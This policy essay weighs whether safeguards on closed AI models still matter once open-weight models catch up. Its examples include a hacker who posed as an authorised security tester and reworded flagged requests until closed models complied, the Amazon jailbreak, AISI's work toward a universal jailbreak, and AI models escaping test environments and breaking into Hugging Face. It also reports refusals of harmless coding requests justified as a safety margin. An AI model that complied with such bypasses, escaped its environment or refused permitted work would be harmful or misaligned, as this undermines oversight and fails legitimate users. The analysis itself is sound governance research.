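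The easiest model to misuse could be a closed one. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness, but until it does, an attacker refused by Claude could go to either of those models.

### Who argues something like this

Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, comes close to the full argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. During the June suspension, he argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 running on their desk. He thinks extreme guardrails on the leading companies' products won't achieve much, and he calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to work instead on better security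 for their own systems and for companies.

Uren's main evidence is the case of a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files. He used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and told them he was running an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and got what he wanted. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine.

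The closed models' safeguards hardly slowed the hacker down, so he didn't need an open model. This case therefore doesn't support the weakest-link argument. Uren concludes that a model can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing who is asking. That is a reason to verify users, which only the provider of a hosted model can do.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, starts from similar facts but reaches a more worried conclusion. It replies to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who plans to defend against misuse by training models to refuse, screening their output and controlling who gets access. None of these defences works on a model that people can download and alter, so the essay argues that open models are likely to undermine most or all of them. It criticises the defences for covering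 too little of the problem, which is compatible with keeping them.

### Where the argument has entered company policy

OpenAI included a version of the argument in its safety policy in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical, the level above, needs them during development too. A section headed "Marginal risk" covers the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what happened and

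- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- announces the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when OpenAI published it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage when the competing models are closed, because OpenAI's safeguards could never be weaker than those of the least careful company. It does very little when the rival has published its weights, because anyone can remove an open model's refusals, so almost any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would then prevent a large reduction in safeguards.

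Under OpenAI's policy, its internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This doesn't require a public announcement, so a capable open model could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the section on marginal risk.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have lowered its requirements under that section. It told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described slower releases, new safety reviews and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those changes came after GLM-5.3's release, but they are weak evidence about the weakest-link argument because OpenAI made them mainly in response to its own models escaping from test environments. Another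 company's open model doesn't reduce that risk.

For a related reason, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to PC Gamer, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics replied that the earlier policy had read as an unconditional promise.

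Kaplan was worried that a company that pauses alone will fall behind in a race. By the weakest-link argument, even a company in the lead should drop its refusals, which Anthropic didn't do. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company lowered none of its existing protections and promised to match competitors' protections when they are more effective and cost about the same. This commitment works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's, since a more careful rival raises the standard. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

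### A baseline that moves

OpenAI's heading refers to a concept that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that debates about open models often listed dangers without asking whether people could already cause the same harm with a search engine or a closed model. They said evaluators should describe the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and then ask how much risk the new model adds.

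Comparing a single release with the models attackers can already download is sensible, because withholding a model that adds nothing to them would prevent no harm.

The comparison causes a problem when every developer uses it and the tools already available include the other developers' latest models. Alaga and Chen made this objection in 2025 in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* Suppose each new release raises the risk by 10% over the one before, and every developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), though no developer has reported an increase of more than 10%. The increase would be about 160% if measured against a baseline fixed before the first release.

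Closed and open developers can each raise the baseline against which the other measures added risk. If a closed developer relaxes its safeguards because an open model is available, the next open developer can compare its model with a less protected closed one, and both can honestly report small increases in risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raise a similar concern in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, where they call the comparison OpenAI used to justify releasing gpt-oss "a moving target". Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

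Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would lead a developer to withhold a model because of risks that other models have already created, which would deprive honest users of the model without protecting anyone. Marginal risk is the better guide to what one release will change. But a policy that uses only marginal risk can approve every release in a series that adds up to a bad result, so total risk is better for judging whether a whole industry's rules are working.

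### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

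The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (2026) gives a more alarming version, in which the government's source said the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

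Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Kimi K2.7, an open model from Moonshot, found the same flaws, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the suspension did not stop anyone from doing what Amazon had reported, and the weakest-link argument was correct about that behaviour. The government has not published evidence against Anthropic's account, but Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, so an independent test would be useful.

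The government may have feared that a wider jailbreak would follow, and it had some reason to. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's work on attacking safeguards, as saying that his team developed a jailbreak for single malicious questions within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, it sometimes worked on malicious tasks with several steps. He called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

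A universal jailbreak of Fable would have given attackers abilities that open models lacked. In tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from the fourth day of the suspension, but Fable without its safeguards was much more capable. The weakest-link argument therefore holds for the tasks in Amazon's report but not for Fable's full ability.

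The suspension also had downsides. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, until the government let selected US organisations use it again on 26 June. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so partners presumably still had Mythos Preview. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described this as an opportunity for Chinese developers. Anthropic's monitoring would no longer have covered any customer who moved to a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2.

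The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on standards for future models. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic's classifiers block requests that Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 will answer. Anthropic's reason is that refusing many probably harmless requests leaves a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers still won't reach the dangerous abilities. This margin can be worth having even when other models answer the blocked requests, as long as open models lack those dangerous abilities. Once an open model can write exploits as well as Fable's underlying model, the margin will no longer keep any unique ability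 from attackers, but honest users will still have harmless requests refused.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposes four criteria. The last column of this table roughly applies them to Amazon's technique, based on Anthropic's description.

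| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets well beyond what existing tools can do | Low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many offensive tasks | Low, on the few flaws reported |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill and few retries | Probably high, since the request was simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Probably high, for the same reason |

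The technique scores low on how much an attacker gains and high on how quickly an attacker could use it. That may partly explain why the government and Anthropic reacted so differently to the same report.

Capability gain measures the marginal risk of a jailbreak, and Anthropic explicitly counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so the baseline will move here too. A jailbreak that gave Fable users the exploit-writing ability of Mythos Preview would have scored high in June and much lower after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. This is reasonable if the score is only used to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a falling score is not a sign that the world has become safer.

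### Time for defenders

Defenders can use a closed model's new ability before attackers get a comparable open model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this interval an adaptation buffer in 2025. She argued that trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading will eventually fail, but that the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability is predictable enough to use. By this argument, safeguards are useful even if open models always catch up, because without them attackers would get the new ability on the same day as defenders.

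Suppose defenders need D months to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, and open models catch up after L months. If safeguards hold until then, attackers can use those flaws for D − L months, or not at all when D is smaller than L. If D is eight and L is four and a half, safeguards reduce the exposure from eight months to three and a half. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that defenders start work on the first day.

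Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use such a buffer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic launched it in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected the work to take many months.

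Attackers had a comparable open model, at least for writing exploits, less than five months later. That was probably not long enough. The fix for PHP2Shell, for example, came out about eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights, and many machines were still exposed a week later. Lambert expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the people who respond to cyberattacks are under strain, but he takes the extra activity as a sign that the system is working.

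Those months were still useful. On an updated machine, GLM-5.3 cannot exploit any flaw repaired before late August, and a shorter buffer would have left more flaws unrepaired. In Hacktron's October test, open models still failed to adapt the PHP2Shell exploit, so the buffer may not have run out yet for the hardest work.

How much a buffer helps depends on how fast defenders can act. Software companies can release a fix within days of writing it. Defences against a biological attack, such as the better screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues recommend, need new rules and cooperation from many suppliers. A lag of a few months would allow time for only a small part of that work, unless defenders began before any model reached the dangerous level.

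The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), accepts much of the case for adaptation. It estimates that open models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones and concludes that efforts to prevent harm are not enough alone. It keeps three existing areas of research, which are assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release, and adds a fourth on society's ability to withstand failures and misuse.

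### Attackers who give up or get caught

Not all casual users switch to an open model when a closed one refuses them, as the fall in Grok images after X began charging suggests. Professionals are more likely to switch. Saxe expects capable private models to transform the criminal economy, because one person could manage several hacking agents at once without a provider watching. Setting up a server for an afternoon is little work for someone who plans to do that.

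Hosted models also give investigators a chance to catch attackers. Anthropic now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a change that it says has hurt it with some customers. It has also promised to tell the government quickly about significant misuse. Attackers who run a private copy of an open model avoid both, so access to open and closed models is not equal, and the difference encourages attackers to switch to open ones.

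This creates a problem for developers, because strict refusals may drive the most careful attackers to private machines, where nobody can see them. A provider could learn more by answering the harmless parts of a suspicious request and watching the account, but that would mean helping someone who may be dangerous. Monitoring is also a benefit of hosted models only when someone acts on the findings. The hacker in Addis Ababa had ten requests flagged over 1,000 sessions, but apparently neither company stopped him because of them, and OALABS learned about him from files on a machine he had broken into.

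### Do open models help defenders more?

Some supporters of open models go further than the weakest-link argument and say that the models make people safer. Lambert thinks they provide balance between attackers and defenders. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that claim is overstated.

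Defenders have a practical reason to want open models. Glasswing covered only selected organisations, and Fable 5 redirects requests to find vulnerabilities to the weaker Opus 4.8, because attackers make the same requests. A small company that wants to check its own code may get more help from an open model that never refuses. Uren says security researchers have become better at finding flaws with open models, even ones weaker than the best closed models. Cisco has released open models specifically for finding flaws.

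Delangue's point about scale holds for flaws that one repair can fix everywhere. It holds less well for organisations that install updates late or not at all, since an attacker needs to find only one such organisation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with leading hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI, however, sells a closed alternative. Nobody appears to have measured whether open models have prevented more attacks than they have enabled.

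Even if open models help defenders more, safeguards on closed models could still be useful. An open model's value to a small company doesn't depend on whether Fable 5 refuses to help a criminal. Defenders object to safeguards that can't distinguish them from attackers, and verified access would solve much of that problem.

### Staying ahead

The premise that open models are as capable as closed ones is the easiest to check, and so far it has not held for the newest closed models. When GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, newer closed models were already well ahead, so their safeguards still withheld abilities that open models lacked. But however far ahead a closed model is, its safeguards don't prevent a crime that an open model can already help commit. Safeguards on an ability matter only until an open model is good enough at it to help with the crime.

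Some people expect closed models to eventually protect everyone from open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that an open model might match the scenario's best closed model of February 2027 about a year later. He thought governments would by then be using far more capable systems, which could find a terrorist group that used the open model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that this would require surveillance of open-model users around the world, which few AI leaders are willing to defend in public and no country could impose alone. The essay adds that an early form of the biological danger already exists, but the protective systems do not.

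Developers can drop some safeguards and keep others. A company could let its model do routine flaw-finding, which Kimi K2.7 can already do, and still block complete attack chains, where its newest model is well ahead. It would have to repeat the comparison for each strong open release, using a copy of the open model with its refusals removed. It could also keep monitoring accounts after a refusal has lost its purpose. Monitoring can show investigators who is using the closed model, and they would have no such record for an equally capable open one.
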